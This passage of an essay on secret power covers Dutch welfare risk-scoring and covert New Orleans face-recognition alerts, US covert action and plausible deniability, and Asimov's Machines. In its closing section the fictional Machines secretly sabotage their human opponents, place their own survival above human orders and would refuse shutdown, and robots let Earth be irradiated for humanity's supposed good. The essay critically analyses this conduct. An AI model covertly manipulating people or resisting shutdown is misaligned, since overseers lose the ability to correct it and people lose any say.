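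Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later described lists of risk indicators from related neighbourhood projects, which included having a partner abroad and being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. These lists don't prove that SyRI used the same indicators, but they show why the judges were right to worry. They also weaken the ministry's argument that secrecy keeps people from gaming the system. The risk of gaming is a good reason to hide an interest in bank balances, since a claimant could move her money, but a poor reason to hide an interest in single mothers, since a claimant can't easily stop being one.

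### Live alerts in New Orleans

SyRI at least had a law behind it. New Orleans had a law against what its police were doing.

In 2020 New Orleans banned police use of face recognition after a campaign by a coalition called Eye on Surveillance, as one of its organisers recalls in Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*. The city council relaxed the ban two years later. The 2022 ordinance let police use the technology only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, not to track people generally in public places. Police had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police then had to report the search to the council.

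The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that some officers had a quicker way to find people from early 2023. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, had more than 200 cameras with face recognition in the city. The software compared passers-by with a watch list that Lagarde had built partly from police mug shots. Project NOLA said in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". When the software found a likely match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The police had no contract with Project NOLA, paid it nothing and could not add or remove names themselves.

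Project NOLA claims the cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests. The Post couldn't verify the number, because the city kept no count and Lagarde published only a small fraction of his matches. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, which the ordinance did not cover. Over roughly the same period, the official procedure through Baton Rouge led to one arrest. Investigators had complained that it was slow and often found nobody, so the officers who used the alerts had some reason to think the lawful method didn't work.

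In one case, a detective investigating the snatching of a mobile phone sent Lagarde still pictures from a city camera, and Lagarde used the suspect's clothing to find better footage of his face. Face recognition then produced a possible name, which the detective checked against photographs and tattoos on social media before getting a warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later a camera in the French Quarter detected him and triggered a live alert. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report said that Lagarde had helped to identify him but mentioned neither face recognition nor the alert.

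Residents could see the cameras, some of which flash red and blue, and Lagarde told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about face recognition from the start. But in most of the arrests for which police supplied detailed records, the police reports didn't mention face recognition, so defendants and judges would not have learned about it from them. The city council had written the rules, but the reports it received included none of these cases. Some officers may have thought that the ordinance didn't apply, so the omissions don't prove that every officer meant to hide something.

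Jason Williams, the district attorney, defended that view by saying that an alert from Lagarde was no different from a tip from a neighbour who thinks she sees a crime from her window. But in many cases the police asked Lagarde to find someone, which weakens the comparison. A neighbour also doesn't compare every passer-by with a list of thousands of faces, and a defence lawyer who knows about her can ask what she saw.

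### After the disclosure

The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In early April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the automated alerts after a captain raised concerns about them. She ordered a review of how many officers had used them, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches had been wrong. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed on suspects' locations to officers by phone, text and email instead of through the app. If the pause was meant to bring the police back within the ordinance, it is not clear that it did.

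Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run live face recognition itself, legally and with limits, such as a ban on identifying people at protests. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that by July the council was considering an ordinance to authorise continued use of Project NOLA's system. Vogel (2026) says the city had "flirted with" this, and that the council and the police were still pushing for the technology.

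The dispute has since widened to drones. In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drone flights (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). The same month, *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* in Current Affairs reported that face-recognition cameras were still operating in the city. In September, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that New Orleans had refused to join a 300-million-dollar federal grant programme for high-tech policing. Campaigner Bruce Reilly's opinion piece in The Lens, *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), complains that nobody was held accountable for breaking the face-recognition rules and that police barely log most of their drone flights.

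The way the police used the alerts fairly clearly fails Kant's test. If they had announced "we will use live alerts despite the ordinance and leave them out of our reports", the council would have stepped in. But live face recognition itself passes the test. London's police use it from vans parked in busy places, and Kirkpatrick argued for it in public.

### From governing to a duty to explain

Lazar's argument goes further than Kant's, because it applies even to power that people might not resist if they knew of it. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. On this definition, a welfare inspectorate governs, and so does a platform that decides which posts to remove. Governing gives some people power over others, so good results are not enough, and it must also meet standards for how they use that power and who may hold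 it. Lazar argues that secret power can't meet these standards, because the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. He calls this the publicity requirement.

People can't hold officials to a rule unless they can tell whether the officials follow it. Lazar also claims that if you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they aren't, because social relations depend partly on how the people in them understand them. This seems too strong. A defendant can't tell what happened in the jury room, but the jurors may still have treated him as an equal. Lazar could reply that everyone knows how juries work, and he does allow the powerful to satisfy the requirement by explaining a whole system instead of each decision.

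He then compares authorisation with consent. It is doubtful whether people can consent to something without knowing what it is. Consent also has to be visible to others. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell no one, your neighbour has good reason to stop your friend driving off. People can withdraw their consent only if they know what they have agreed to and whether it is still in force. New Orleans fits the comparison well. The council had authorised searches through Baton Rouge, but it could hardly approve or stop live alerts that its reports did not mention.

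Another of Lazar's examples fits these cases less well than the comparison with consent. A town decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random in secret and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop, but he can't prove that he has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed, because you have no reason to obey someone whose claim you can't check. The argument is convincing for orders, but a hidden system usually gives none. SyRI could work without anyone in Capelle recognising its authority, so secrecy didn't stop it from working, even though secrecy would have ruined the constables' authority.

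If the public must be able to check how officials use power, officials must be able to explain how they use it. Lazar thinks they owe this explanation mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected. The man who snatched the phone was guilty of theft and may have little to complain about, but other residents can complain that the police found him in a way their council had not allowed.

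To meet this duty, officials only have to be able to explain their decisions when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. She should be able to learn what rules and evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent out thousands of demands to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system calculated debts by averaging people's incomes, which Lazar says the government had no right to do. People could object to this method without understanding the computer code.

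Lazar argues that even when officials can show that a decision was right, they should explain how they reached it, because people also have a stake in how officials decide and whether they have the right to. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision was wrong. He thinks institutions that use algorithms can show what they relied on, just as a benefits officer can show which file she read and which rule she applied, whatever was going on in her mind. This is a reply to the objection that people rarely know their own reasons and make up explanations afterwards, so it is unfair to expect more of machines.

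One could also argue that private companies need only their users' consent. Lazar replies that the data people share can reveal things about others who never agreed, and that consent counts for little if refusing isn't a reasonable option. Lagarde makes a version of the consent argument when he says that Project NOLA is accountable to the businesses that host its cameras, since they can turn them off. The bar owners agreed to the cameras, but nobody asked the people walking past.

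### Enforcement that depends on a secret

The most serious objection is that some enforcement works only if its details are secret. Suppose a tax office audits everyone who claims more than 5,000 euros in expenses. If it publishes this rule, many people will claim 4,999. Honest taxpayers will then pay more to make up the difference, and the people who gain most will be those who can afford an adviser to study the rules. Fairness, as well as efficiency, is therefore a reason to keep the threshold secret. The Dutch ministry made this kind of argument for SyRI, and it has some merit.

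Lazar accepts that other considerations may sometimes override the publicity requirement. But he thinks the objection is mainly a reason not to tell the people who might cheat. Officials can instead explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting, as an army should do when it uses AI against an enemy. This is a good answer if representatives can get the facts, though Buitenweg's repeated questions about one town suggest that they may have to press officials for them.

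The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a more general solution in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He points out that democracy needs publicity to hold officials to account, but that some policies citizens want would fail if officials disclosed them. He argues that officials may keep such a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is itself public, a requirement called second-order publicity. Officials must make the case for secrecy openly, and citizens or their representatives must have a real chance to reject it, even if officials believe that citizens would have agreed if asked.

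SyRI comes close to passing. A public law established it and listed the data it could use, and anyone could see that the risk model was secret. Outsiders could and did argue about the arrangement. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, remarked that the list of data seemed designed to give officials as much leeway as possible. The claimants could sue because they knew roughly what they were challenging.

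Yet the court struck the law down, and it was right to think that a public decision to keep a secret doesn't settle whether officials are keeping it for good reasons. Even after parliament has approved a secret model, someone outside the ministry has to check whether it penalises immigrants or gets most of its reports wrong. An independent inspector with access to the model, the power to stop a project and a duty to publish error rates might have provided the safeguards the court wanted without revealing the cut-off.

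New Orleans fails Thompson's test because the public rule forbade what the police were doing in private. In one respect the ordinance made matters worse, because a resident who read it would have got a false idea of how the police were using face recognition, and the reports would have confirmed that idea for a councillor who read them. If the council had passed the 2025 proposal after an open debate, later alerts could have passed the test, but the earlier ones would still have been unauthorised.

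So a public rule needs someone to check that officials follow it. New York has a law that requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology, and an inspector general who investigates whether they comply. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* describes the inspector general's findings. The department's main unit ran about 26,000 face-recognition analyses in 2025. According to police records, about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 had no supervisory review, and officers had sent 98 requests to a federal agency without following the department's own procedure. New Yorkers know about these serious failures because it was an official's job to look for them, whereas people in New Orleans depended on a newspaper.

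### When disclosure doesn't explain

Publicity of this kind remedies secrecy but does less about opacity. By the government's account, SyRI was secret but used a simple decision tree. If so, an official could have explained it to a flagged resident in a few minutes. Face recognition can be public but opaque. Everyone may know that a camera compares faces with a list, but even the software's designers may be unable to explain why it mistook one man for another.

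Lazar doesn't think citizens need a technical explanation of the software, but they do need to know how often it is wrong, which a city can measure without understanding how it works. In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past the cameras in a day, and five of them are on the watch list. The software recognises four of the five and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, so it sends about 14 alerts, about ten of them false. A council could use these figures to decide whether to allow the system, and officers who saw them would know not to trust an alert by itself. Nobody could make this calculation in New Orleans, because neither the police nor Project NOLA had published a full record of the matches.

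Opacity is harder to deal with when a model learns its own warning signs. The Dutch law left room for such a model, although the court accepted that the government wasn't using one at the time. If the government had used one, parliament would have approved a secret rule that no official had written and perhaps none could state. Members could have debated whether to have such a system and asked for tests of whom it flagged, but they couldn't have debated the rule itself, even behind closed doors.

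## Covert action by states and plausible deniability

The secret alerts in New Orleans seem to have developed informally between a camera operator and some officers. The United States government has also hidden its use of force as a matter of written policy. In June 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military affairs, issued directive NSC 10/2, ordering the CIA to run "covert operations" against hostile states and in support of friendly ones. Under the definition quoted in the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, each operation was to be planned so that outsiders would not see the government's role and so that, if they discovered it, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

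NSC 10/2 required covert operations to be planned so that the US government's responsibility stayed hidden and could be plausibly denied if an operation was uncovered. The operations could include propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition and help for guerrillas, but not ordinary spying or open fighting by recognised armed forces.

In memos from May and June 1948, CIA director Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter complained about drafts that gave outsiders a say over covert operations. One draft, he wrote, would create authority "in a delicate field of operation" without the responsibility. The memos appear in the CIA's *The CIA under Harry Truman* (1994). Hillenkoetter was defending his agency's control over such operations, but authority without responsibility is also a good description of plausible deniability.

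### Who gave the order

To plausibly deny an operation, a government has to remove any evidence that links the operation to it. It hires foreigners, supplies weapons that anyone might own and pays with money that nobody has to account for. According to the State Department, the CIA got responsibility for covert operations partly because it had such money and could spend it with little risk of exposure in Washington. So the operations were hidden from many American officials as well as from foreign governments.

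Officials later extended the idea to protect their superiors. A president who wants to be able to deny ordering a killing can only hint at it, like the mayor who asked her contractor for a quiet weekend. His CIA director doesn't ask whether he means diplomacy or killing, because a clear answer would end the deniability. Afterwards the president can say he meant diplomacy, the director can say he was following orders, and both may believe what they say.

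Something like this may have happened with the CIA's plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, which a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975. Its report blames deniability for making communication between the CIA and senior officials "convoluted and imprecise". Even with more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony, the committee could not establish whether any president had authorised the plots. The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* leave open whether a president gave the order and the denial worked, or officials acted without a president's order. The remedy depends on the answer, since voters can remove a president who orders murders, but an agency that nobody controls needs new rules.

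The committee also warned of "floating authorization". When John McCone replaced Allen Dulles as CIA director in 1961, officials who were using gangsters to try to kill Castro didn't tell McCone about the plot, so he could not cancel it. They later argued that Dulles's approval still held.

From the mid-1950s, a small group of senior officials formally reviewed the CIA's larger operations and sometimes rejected them. But until 1963 the CIA director decided what to submit. The Church Committee estimated that the reviewers had individually considered only 14 per cent of the several thousand projects since 1961. The others were cheap and low-risk, which is a reasonable excuse for not reviewing each one. That excuse doesn't apply to the coup that President Nixon told the CIA to promote in Chile in 1970, because he bypassed the reviewers altogether.

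### Guns for the Dominican dissidents

The operation against Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic is easier to defend than most covert operations. Trujillo had ruled the country since 1930. His soldiers massacred thousands of Haitians in 1937, and his agents tried to kill the president of Venezuela in 1960. The Church Committee condemned assassination but refused to rule out helping dissidents overthrow tyrants, because foreign countries had helped the American revolutionaries do the same.

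The committee found that the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both wanted Trujillo removed. American officials encouraged a group of Dominican dissidents and gave them pistols and rifles. The CIA director and the State Department's head of Latin American affairs knew that the group meant to kill him if it could, and by early May 1961 Kennedy knew too.

By then US officials were having second thoughts. In April a CIA-trained force had invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and been defeated, and officials did not feel ready for what might follow Trujillo's death. They decided not to hand over machine guns the CIA had already sent, and asked the dissidents to "turn off" the assassination. The dissidents replied that it was their affair. On 29 May Washington cabled its consul that the United States must not be associated with political assassination, but that he should keep telling the dissidents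 it supported their position. Gunmen shot Trujillo dead the next day.

The cable may have been sincere, but it also gave the government a document to cite if the killing went badly and grounds to claim the dissidents' gratitude if it went well. The Americans had helped make the killing possible but could not call it off, and the committee found the same pattern in other coups.

The results for Dominicans were mixed. Trujillo's son had most of the conspirators killed before the family left the country that November. In December 1962 voters elected Juan Bosch, a writer who had opposed Trujillo from exile, but the army overthrew him after seven months. A civil war broke out in 1965, and the United States sent more than 20,000 troops. Trujillo might otherwise have ruled for another decade, so the killing may still have done more good than harm. But Dominicans had no say in whether a foreign government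 armed some of them, and Americans got the full account only in 1975, after Eisenhower and Kennedy had both died.

### Counting the attempts

Political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched the US National Archives, presidential libraries and other collections for every American attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. Her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones between 1947 and 1989. A review in War on the Rocks (2019) quotes her finding that the covert attempts failed "more than 60 percent of the time".

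In a 2016 Washington Post article based on a slightly earlier count of 66 covert attempts, O'Rourke said that 26 had succeeded, meaning that a government backed by the United States came to power. Success rates varied widely by method. Only 5 of 36 attempts to help armed groups overthrow a government worked, compared with 9 of 14 coups and about 12 of 16 efforts to influence elections.

*Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an anti-war website's essay about the book, argues that officials kept choosing a method that usually failed because secrecy let them use power without democratic constraint. A more respectable reason is that secrecy can help keep a war from growing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American officials knew but kept quiet because publicity might have forced them to widen the war, as the political scientist Austin Carson describes in *Secret Wars*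 (2018). Even a denial that nobody quite believes can allow two nuclear powers to step back. This is a serious argument for deniability, though it applies best when the rival government knows the truth and only the public is misled.

O'Rourke also reported that countries whose governments fell were afterwards less democratic and more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing. This finding is harder to interpret than the failure rate, because the United States tended to intervene in places that were already in trouble. Some would have had civil wars anyway. Researchers can compare them with seemingly similar countries that were left alone, but they can't be sure the countries were alike in the ways that matter.

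She also defines success by whether Washington got what it wanted, which leaves out how the people affected fared. By that standard the CIA and British intelligence succeeded in Iran in 1953, when they helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and strengthen the shah. American officials defended the coup as saving Iran from communism. Iranians then lived under an increasingly repressive monarchy until the revolution of 1979.

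The dataset also omits operations that are still secret. These probably stayed hidden better than average, so the finding that most operations O'Rourke studied failed to remain covert may make secrecy look harder to keep than it is. The success rate could be wrong too. On the 2016 figures, adding 14 undiscovered successes and no undiscovered failures would raise it from 39 to 50 per cent. Historians have probably looked closely at most coups, because a government's fall is hard to hide, but secret money in a close election leaves less evidence.

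Even so, the evidence counts against assuming that experts acting in secret will get what they want. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, notes that common explanations for the failures include poor intelligence and unreliable local partners, and argues that the way agencies planned together also mattered. The officials in these cases had large budgets and were often sure that they understood the country concerned.

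### Manipulation and self-defence

In *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, the political theorist Charles Beitz (1989) objects that covert operations are often manipulative and sometimes anonymous, and that they let executive officials escape democratic control. These objections would apply even if every operation succeeded. Beitz cites Robert Goodin's definition of manipulation as power used deceptively and against what its targets would presumably want. Secret coercion can also be manipulation under that definition. For example, Iranians who joined a crowd in 1953 without knowing that foreign agents had paid its organisers were helping to carry out those agents' plan.

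Beitz's first complaint is that covert action deceives and interferes with foreigners, and the second is that citizens at home lose control over what their government does in their name. Better oversight in Washington could address the second complaint without doing much about the first. Beitz doubts that it would address even the second, and asks whether any form of accountability could control the unauthorised use of executive power.

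William Colby, who directed the CIA from 1973 to 1976, thought the constitution could handle covert action. Colby (1989) argues that a democracy must have some secrets, and that covert action should meet the tests of self-defence and proportionality. The tests are sensible, but Beitz calls Colby's reading of self-defence extremely elastic. The record supports Beitz. Of the leaders in the cases the Church Committee studied, only Castro posed a physical threat to the United States, and only during the missile crisis of 1962, two years after the plots against him began.

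Cécile Fabre's *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018) offers a more careful defence of one kind of interference, non-violent meddling in another country's elections to prevent or end large-scale violations of human rights. She finds it puzzling that people often condemn such meddling more strongly than war, which is far more destructive.

Fabre imagines that Jones, the elected president of a country called Blue, has invaded a neighbour's eastern province and will continue the invasion if he is re-elected. His opponent, Smith, would negotiate. Fabre argues that people have democratic rights only insofar as using them tends to protect human rights, including those of foreigners. In her view, citizens who vote to continue the invasion forfeit their right to have Jones elected, much as an attacker forfeits his right not to be harmed in self-defence. The neighbour may therefore fund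 Smith's campaign and, more controversially, tamper with the vote count.

Her real example is the Yugoslav election of 2000, in which foreign governments helped the opposition defeat Slobodan Milošević. An international tribunal had already indicted him for crimes against humanity, and his security forces had violently repressed peaceful opponents.

Not every Jones voter wants the war, and some may believe a false promise of peace, as many Americans did when they voted for Lyndon Johnson in 1964. Fabre replies that if such a voter knew the truth, she would either reject Jones, and so should welcome the interference, or vote for him anyway, and so forfeit her right. The first half of this reply seems too quick, because a voter might be glad that Jones lost and still object to a foreign government deciding the result for her. Other voters support Jones despite the war because he would help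 the poor. Fabre accepts that interference may infringe their rights, but says it can still be justified, as a just war can be even though it harms innocent people.

Fabre claims only that there is sometimes a real case for interference, and that other reasons may outweigh it. She warns that hacking, disinformation and vote tampering could destroy trust in elections and do more harm than sanctions or even a very short war.

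Her argument shows that some voters would have no complaint if the facts were as she describes them. In practice, the intervening government judges the facts, and it has its own interests in the result. If it acts openly, others can dispute its claim that Jones threatens anyone. Funding an opposition party or threatening sanctions can work in the open, and much of the American help in Yugoslavia went through publicly funded organisations. Tampering with the count works only in secret, so an error there would be the hardest to correct.

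### Dirty hands and clean records

Suppose the government is right about the facts and secret force is the best option. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) that the best option can still be morally wrong. He describes a politician who has promised to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the politician's officers have caught a rebel leader who may know where the bombs are. The politician orders them to torture him, although he believes torture is always wrong.

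Walzer thinks the politician may have been right to give the order but is still guilty of a serious wrong. A good politician would know he was guilty and feel it, while one who cared only about politics would pretend he had done nothing wrong.

Walzer prefers the answer he finds in *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian revolutionaries. They think they are justified in killing a tyrannical official but that the killer should die for it, and he accepts his execution. Politicians rarely face anything like this. Walzer would like the public to honour them for the good they achieved and punish them for the wrong they did to achieve it, but he doubts that we have a way to do this.

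To do either, the public has to know who was responsible. Cole concludes in *Covert Operations* that leaders who order certain covert operations would have to admit their guilt publicly afterwards and explain why they acted. A president could still keep the operation secret while it was under way, by signing an order, locking it away and answering for it when the danger had passed. Deniability is incompatible with this requirement because its aim is that he never has to answer for the operation.

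Some people would object to Walzer that an act can't be both right and wrong. Cole contrasts Walzer's view with the Christian just war tradition, which sets stricter limits on force instead of accepting that rulers must do evil. But even a justified act can leave someone with a claim to an explanation. In 1970 American officials encouraged Chilean plotters who planned to kidnap General René Schneider, the army commander, and he was fatally shot. The Church Committee found that the Americans had not wanted him dead but should have foreseen the risk. His sons later sued Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, but American courts dismissed the case as a political question that judges should not decide.

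The CIA sometimes looked for people who would not feel guilty. When officials were planning to kill Lumumba in 1960, the head of the Africa Division recommended an agent who would do something wrong if ordered to, "without pangs of conscience", and who could "rationalize all actions". An agent like that is useful for a deniable killing partly because he won't feel a need to confess.

The Church Committee tried to restore presidents' responsibility by holding that they must answer for major activities during their administrations, even those they did not authorise, and that they should have known about the plots. This standard removes much of a president's incentive to avoid finding out. It is harsh on a president whose staff deceived him, which the committee seemed to accept when it called the standard demanding.

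### Signed findings

Congress had already begun to change the rules. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of December 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation unless the president issued a "finding" that the operation was important to national security and told Congress about it. In 1976 President Ford banned political assassination by government employees, and the Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee. A 1980 law limited the briefings to that committee and its counterpart in the House. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, later known as the Gang of Eight.

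This is a form of second-order publicity, since a public law specifies who may approve secret operations and who must be told about them. Under that law, the government can still deny an operation to a foreign rival, but the president can no longer plausibly deny it to Congress.

The law gave legislators a right to be told about covert operations but no power to veto them. In 1975 members of Congress were briefed on a CIA operation in Angola's civil war, but the Senate voted to cut off its funding only after newspapers had revealed it. The members who knew could not make their case in public. When briefings are most restricted, a legislator may not even be able to consult staff or lawyers. After Senator Jay Rockefeller was told about a secret surveillance programme in 2003, he sent the vice-president a handwritten letter saying he couldn't judge it without consulting them, and kept a copy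 in a safe.

The executive could also comply while telling Congress very little. In early 1984 the CIA helped mine Nicaragua's harbours. Its director, William Casey, had mentioned the mines only in passing during a long briefing. Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and generally supported the CIA, wrote Casey a furious letter when he learned the extent of the agency's role.

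The reforms failed more seriously in the Iran-contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, officials under President Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran, and some of them used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had voted to stop arming. Reagan signed a finding in which he authorized the sales and directed the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales only after a Lebanese magazine reported them. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the diverted profits so that the president could deny knowing about them.

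In *Imposing a Standard*, Treverton (1989), who had worked for the Church Committee, proposed a test that might have stopped the arms sales to Iran. He says officials should ask whether an operation could survive exposure while it was still going on, whether it contradicts what the government says openly, what signal it will send, and what they will do if it fails. The sales did badly on the first two questions, because the United States was publicly urging other countries not to sell Iran weapons. But officials apply this test to their own operations, and Poindexter's colleagues evidently expected to keep their secret.

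In 1991 Congress required presidents to put findings in writing and banned approval after the fact. That closed some of the gaps, and presidents since the 1970s have probably had more trouble disowning an operation than Eisenhower or Kennedy would have. This partly answers Beitz's question, though committees can report only the violations they discover.

None of this gave Nicaraguans a say, since they had no representative on either intelligence committee. Their government could bring a complaint to the International Court of Justice only because the American role had become public. The court ruled in 1986 that the mining was unlawful, but the United States had already withdrawn from the case and did not accept the judgment.

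## Asimov's Machines: hidden correction of a world economy

The officials who ran covert operations often misjudged the countries they interfered in, and they had a stake in the result. In *I, Robot*, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1950) imagined secret rulers with neither fault. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in the book, is set in 2052. Four Regions have replaced nations, and each has a huge computer called a Machine. Together the Machines plan the world economy, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines can't enforce their instructions, but people follow them because the advice is good.

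The Machines count as robots, so they obey the Three Laws of Robotics that Asimov had invented for earlier stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless doing so would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so would break either of the others. The laws are built into a robot's brain, so it can't choose to ignore them.

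### Small failures

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed mistakes that shouldn't happen. World Steel has made 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers. The mistakes are minor, but he fears that wars will return if people lose faith in the Machines. He secretly has someone ask a Machine about the steel, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Engineers can't check the Machines either, because each generation helped design a more complicated one, and after about ten steps no human can follow the result.

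Stephen Byerley visits the heads of the four Regions, and none of them is worried. In the East, waste has risen from about 0.001 per cent of output to just under 0.1 per cent, but the yeast industry that feeds the Region has grown twentyfold and become more complicated.

Byerley then finds that several people connected with the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who oppose the Machines. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant when a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine had permitted the new plant without warning him to modernise. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, resigned after a cave-in. He insisted that he had followed the Machine's figures, but when officials ran his data through it again, it gave different answers. Five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men behind the mercury mines are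 also members.

Byerley concludes that members of the Society for Humanity are disobeying the Machines to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make executives swear that they don't belong to it.

### Calvin's guess

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience can't upset the Machines' plans because they allow for it. If an executive always makes 25 per cent more steel than his Machine recommends, it can get 100,000 tons by recommending 80,000. Since neither error nor disobedience can explain the failures, Calvin infers that the Machines are causing them on purpose, to move their opponents out of positions of influence.

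She derives this from the First Law. The Machines work for everyone, so for them the law protects humanity as a whole instead of each person. They may not injure humanity or stand by while something else does. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first. This reasoning reverses the order of the Three Laws, which put a robot's survival after people's safety and people's orders. Because everyone's safety now depends on the Machines' survival, they have to refuse an order to shut down.

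Calvin admits she is guessing. Her theory explains a good deal, but nobody connects the layoffs at Tientsin with the Society, and Byerley never asks how many members run businesses that are doing well. Deseret News (2026) introduces the story by saying the Machines are starting to glitch, which is how it looks to most people in the story. If Calvin is right, the Machines are coercing people in the wide sense, by taking away their positions and options. The coercion is also covert and deniable, because each setback looks like bad luck or somebody's mistake.

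Calvin gives two reasons why the Machines tell nobody that they are directing humanity's future. The knowledge would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which the Machines are not allowed to do, and people would resist changes that were good for them. The best future might be a pastoral society, one of great cities, a caste system or anarchy, and Calvin thinks only the Machines can know which. Sidgwick's esoteric morality also kept people ignorant for the general good, but Calvin goes further by counting the knowledge itself as an injury.

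The Machines' method does less harm than Byerley's proposed ban, which he admits would take away some basic civil liberties and which would punish every member of the Society for Humanity. The Machines do only as much harm as they need to. Vrasayana has a new job with less pay and responsibility, and nobody died in the cave-in. If the threat to peace was real, the secret policy seems kinder. But Byerley would have had to go to Congress, where people could have argued against the ban, while Villafranca can't even show that anyone did anything to him.

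### The Zeroth Law

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov made the wider rule a separate law. The Zeroth Law ranks above the First and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Two robots, Daneel Olivaw and the telepathic Giskard Reventlov, work out this law for themselves. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (Reger, 2025) recounts how they then allow Earth's enemies to make the planet slowly uninhabitable with radiation, because the robots think humanity will be better off if people have to leave and settle the galaxy.

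Calvin's limit on harm doesn't rule this out. She says a Machine may harm someone only minimally, and only to save a greater number. But if that number includes everyone who will ever live in the galaxy, almost any harm to the people now living on one planet can seem small.

The robots have doubts of their own. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article for computer professionals, Clarke (1993) quotes a roboticist in the novel who asks how a robot could ever see an injury to humanity, since humanity is an abstraction and not a person you can point to. The robot later replies that it can sense the combined mental activity of Earth's population, and Clarke suggests that robots who reason like this may be learning sophistry. A robot can sense that people exist without knowing whether they would be better off elsewhere. Giskard lets the radiation spread without settling the question, and his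 uncertainty about whether he was right destroys his brain.

Daneel continues to guide history in secret for thousands of years. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he tells a human traveller, Golan Trevize, that in practice the robots could never decide what injures humanity. Trevize has already chosen the galaxy's future for them, preferring a single shared consciousness to rule by either of two rival powers. The robots have relied on one man's judgement for a decision they could not make themselves, and nobody has consulted the rest of the galaxy.

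### Whether people would consent

Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. The term fits the Machines' treatment of humanity in general, but it fits Vrasayana's case poorly, because he loses his plant for other people's benefit. A defence based on what people would agree to must therefore be acceptable to both those who gain and those who lose.

Sometimes it is reasonable to act on the consent someone would have given. A surgeon who treats an unconscious accident victim can't ask him, so she does what he would probably want. When he wakes up, she tells him what she did, and he can complain. The Machines could ask people at any time but never do, and they don't tell people afterwards what they did.

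A defender can reply that asking for consent would spoil the benefit, which is a good reason to hide some things. A patient may get less relief from a placebo if she knows what it is, but she can agree beforehand to join a trial in which she might receive one. Similarly, people could vote to let the Machines make small, unannounced corrections to the economy. Vrasayana would still lose his business to a competitor without knowing whether a Machine had intended it, but he would know that the Machines were allowed to make such corrections.

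Calvin's first reason for secrecy rules out even a vote, because holding one would tell people that machines were directing their future. But it matters why they would be unhappy. A patient may dread hearing her prognosis and still want the treatment, and she can ask her doctor not to tell her. Someone upset to learn that a machine has been running his life may think he should have had a say. Calvin treats this reaction as hurt pride, but it is also an objection, and sparing his feelings doesn't answer it. She also doesn't seem very worried about the harm of people knowing, since she tells Byerley her theory and later tells the reporter who narrates the book.

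Calvin's other reason is that people would resist, which means they would refuse if asked. A defender has to say that they would agree if they knew everything the Machines know. Perhaps they would, but only the Machines could tell us that, and they could judge that well-informed people would accept whatever future the Machines thought best. We can still use hypothetical consent to reject some futures ourselves. It is hard to believe that anyone would choose a caste system without knowing her own caste, yet Calvin's list of possible futures includes one.

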